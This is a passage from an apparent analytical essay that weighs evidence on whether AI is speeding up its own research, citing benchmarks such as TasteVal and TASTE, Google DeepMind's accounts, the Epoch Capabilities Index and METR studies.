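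Even if the curve does bend upward, a few months of data can't distinguish explosive growth, which reaches infinity in finite time, from growth that is only faster than exponential. Ord points out that if ability A grows at a rate of A × log(A), it eventually overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having an AI model sort 540 of the final submissions by originality. The model found no component that was new to the research literature, either in those submissions or in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention. Still, the trend could slow once tuning and recombining stop producing gains.

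Two further results bear on whether an AI can tell an improvement from a mistake:

- On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule, so that models had to devise their own measure of progress, as researchers often do. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could still be chance.
- The best human experts began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

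The models compare better with experts when cost is taken into account. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert's, so a laboratory could buy about 32 of the model's attempts for the price of one expert's. More thinking may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its costs rose by 53% and its multiplier by 38%. Kruel had quoted Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, on the possibility that even the best algorithms get strongly diminishing returns from extra computing. Here the returns diminished only mildly, but the uncertainty is wide enough to include no gain at all.

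TasteVal's most important limitation is that it covers only one part of the loop. It shows that models have become better at a task that AI research requires, but it doesn't measure how much older models helped to build newer ones. The models may have improved because companies spent more on chips, data and staff.

### Choosing what to work on

Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problem for their models. Choosing a problem is a different skill, and there is weaker evidence that AI has it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced researchers to compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research, discuss their disagreements and score the pairs again. The researchers would agree with each other about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so chance can move the result by about ten percentage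 points either way, and Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

Anthropic got more favourable figures from real research sessions, according to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*. Claude Opus 4.7's proposed next step was rated better than the human researcher's in 50% of cases, and a Claude Mythos model's was rated better in 60%.

The two results are compatible, since choosing the next step in someone else's project is a smaller judgement than deciding whether the project is worthwhile. Models that are good at the first and poor at the second would speed up research while people still set its direction. That loop would be gradual unless models caught up on choosing projects too. However, Baig and colleagues compared the models with researchers' opinions, which can be wrong, rather than with how the proposals turned out.

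### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

All of these tests cover parts of the research process. In October 2026, Google DeepMind assessed the whole process in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, and said that AI has automated some components while people remain involved.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The new Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

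This is the most direct evidence so far against a fast loop, at least at one large laboratory up to that autumn. It also shows that we can learn little from the share of code that AI writes, since writing code is only one part of the work.

The following month, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI now helps design, tune and debug its successors and generate their training data, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026). Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and Kavukcuoglu credited AI's help for both the faster schedule and the models' quality. He didn't claim that the self-improvement process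 runs on its own.

Both accounts could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help might be a major reason progress has kept its old pace instead of slowing. Things may also have changed in the autumn, though a few weeks is very little time for that. Four releases in five weeks needn't mean four times as much research, because the models are variants of one family with different trade-offs between speed and depth.

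A company has reasons both to understate and to overstate how much AI speeds up its work. Reporting a large acceleration to safety reviewers could oblige it to adopt stronger safeguards, while investors may like to hear that its AI is helping to build itself. The October report is at least based on measurements. Impressions of speed can be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR let 16 experienced programmers use AI on a random half of 246 tasks. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but the tasks took them 19% longer with AI than without it. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the experiment is still a good reason to ask for measurements.

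Outside tests of Argon show how easily a single model can look like a leap. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives it 53 points on the firm's index, 23 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above its smaller Flash class. But Google hadn't released a model above the Flash class for over seven months, and Argon scored only 12 points more than the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. It tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and generated more than twice as much text per task. Part of the 23-point gain therefore reflects a long gap between releases, and part reflects catching up with a rival, which a company can do without any feedback loop.

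Senior people at several laboratories expect more. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a joint statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories write that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that it is hard to predict how much this will accelerate progress. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace. This is a forecast by well-informed people, and its wording implies that full automation hasn't happened yet.

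### The trend across all laboratories

A loop fast enough to matter should eventually show up in overall AI progress. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index is probably the best single measure of that progress. It combines more than 40 benchmarks into one scale, as Clark explains, so it can track progress over many years even though individual tests keep becoming too easy for new models.

In September 2026 Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. On 9 November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was ahead of the trend and five points above the previous record, or about four months' progress at the earlier pace. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later.

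Such an index would quickly reveal a feedback loop only if the loop sped up progress a lot. Suppose AI's help made progress 10% faster. The index would then rise by 15.4 points a year instead of 14, and after six months the best score would be only 0.7 points higher than otherwise. A single new model can be further from the trend than that, so nobody would notice. If AI's help doubled the pace, the index would gain an extra 14 points after a year, which would be obvious. The steady rise up to September is therefore evidence against a loop that had already been doubling the pace for a year or more, but a gradual loop remains entirely possible. A fast loop that began in the autumn of 2026 might so far have produced little more than a couple of scores like those of November.

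Epoch estimated in December 2025 that the index's growth had almost doubled in the spring of 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The index then rose steadily at the new pace. The speedup came roughly when companies began spending heavily on training models to reason through problems by trial and error. AI was doing little AI research at the time, so people's ideas and spending can evidently speed up progress without a feedback loop.

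Equal steps on this index, as with chess ratings, can correspond to equal multiples of something else. While the index rose in a straight line, METR found that the length of the software tasks AI could complete doubled every few months.

The effect of spending is the hardest to separate out. Epoch has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. A gradual loop could make an index climb steadily while its inputs multiply, but so could a fading loop that companies keep going by buying more chips. A company could find out which it is by holding its chips and staff fixed for a year and measuring whether its AI kept improving, and how fast. No company has an obvious reason to try this while its competitors are still buying chips.
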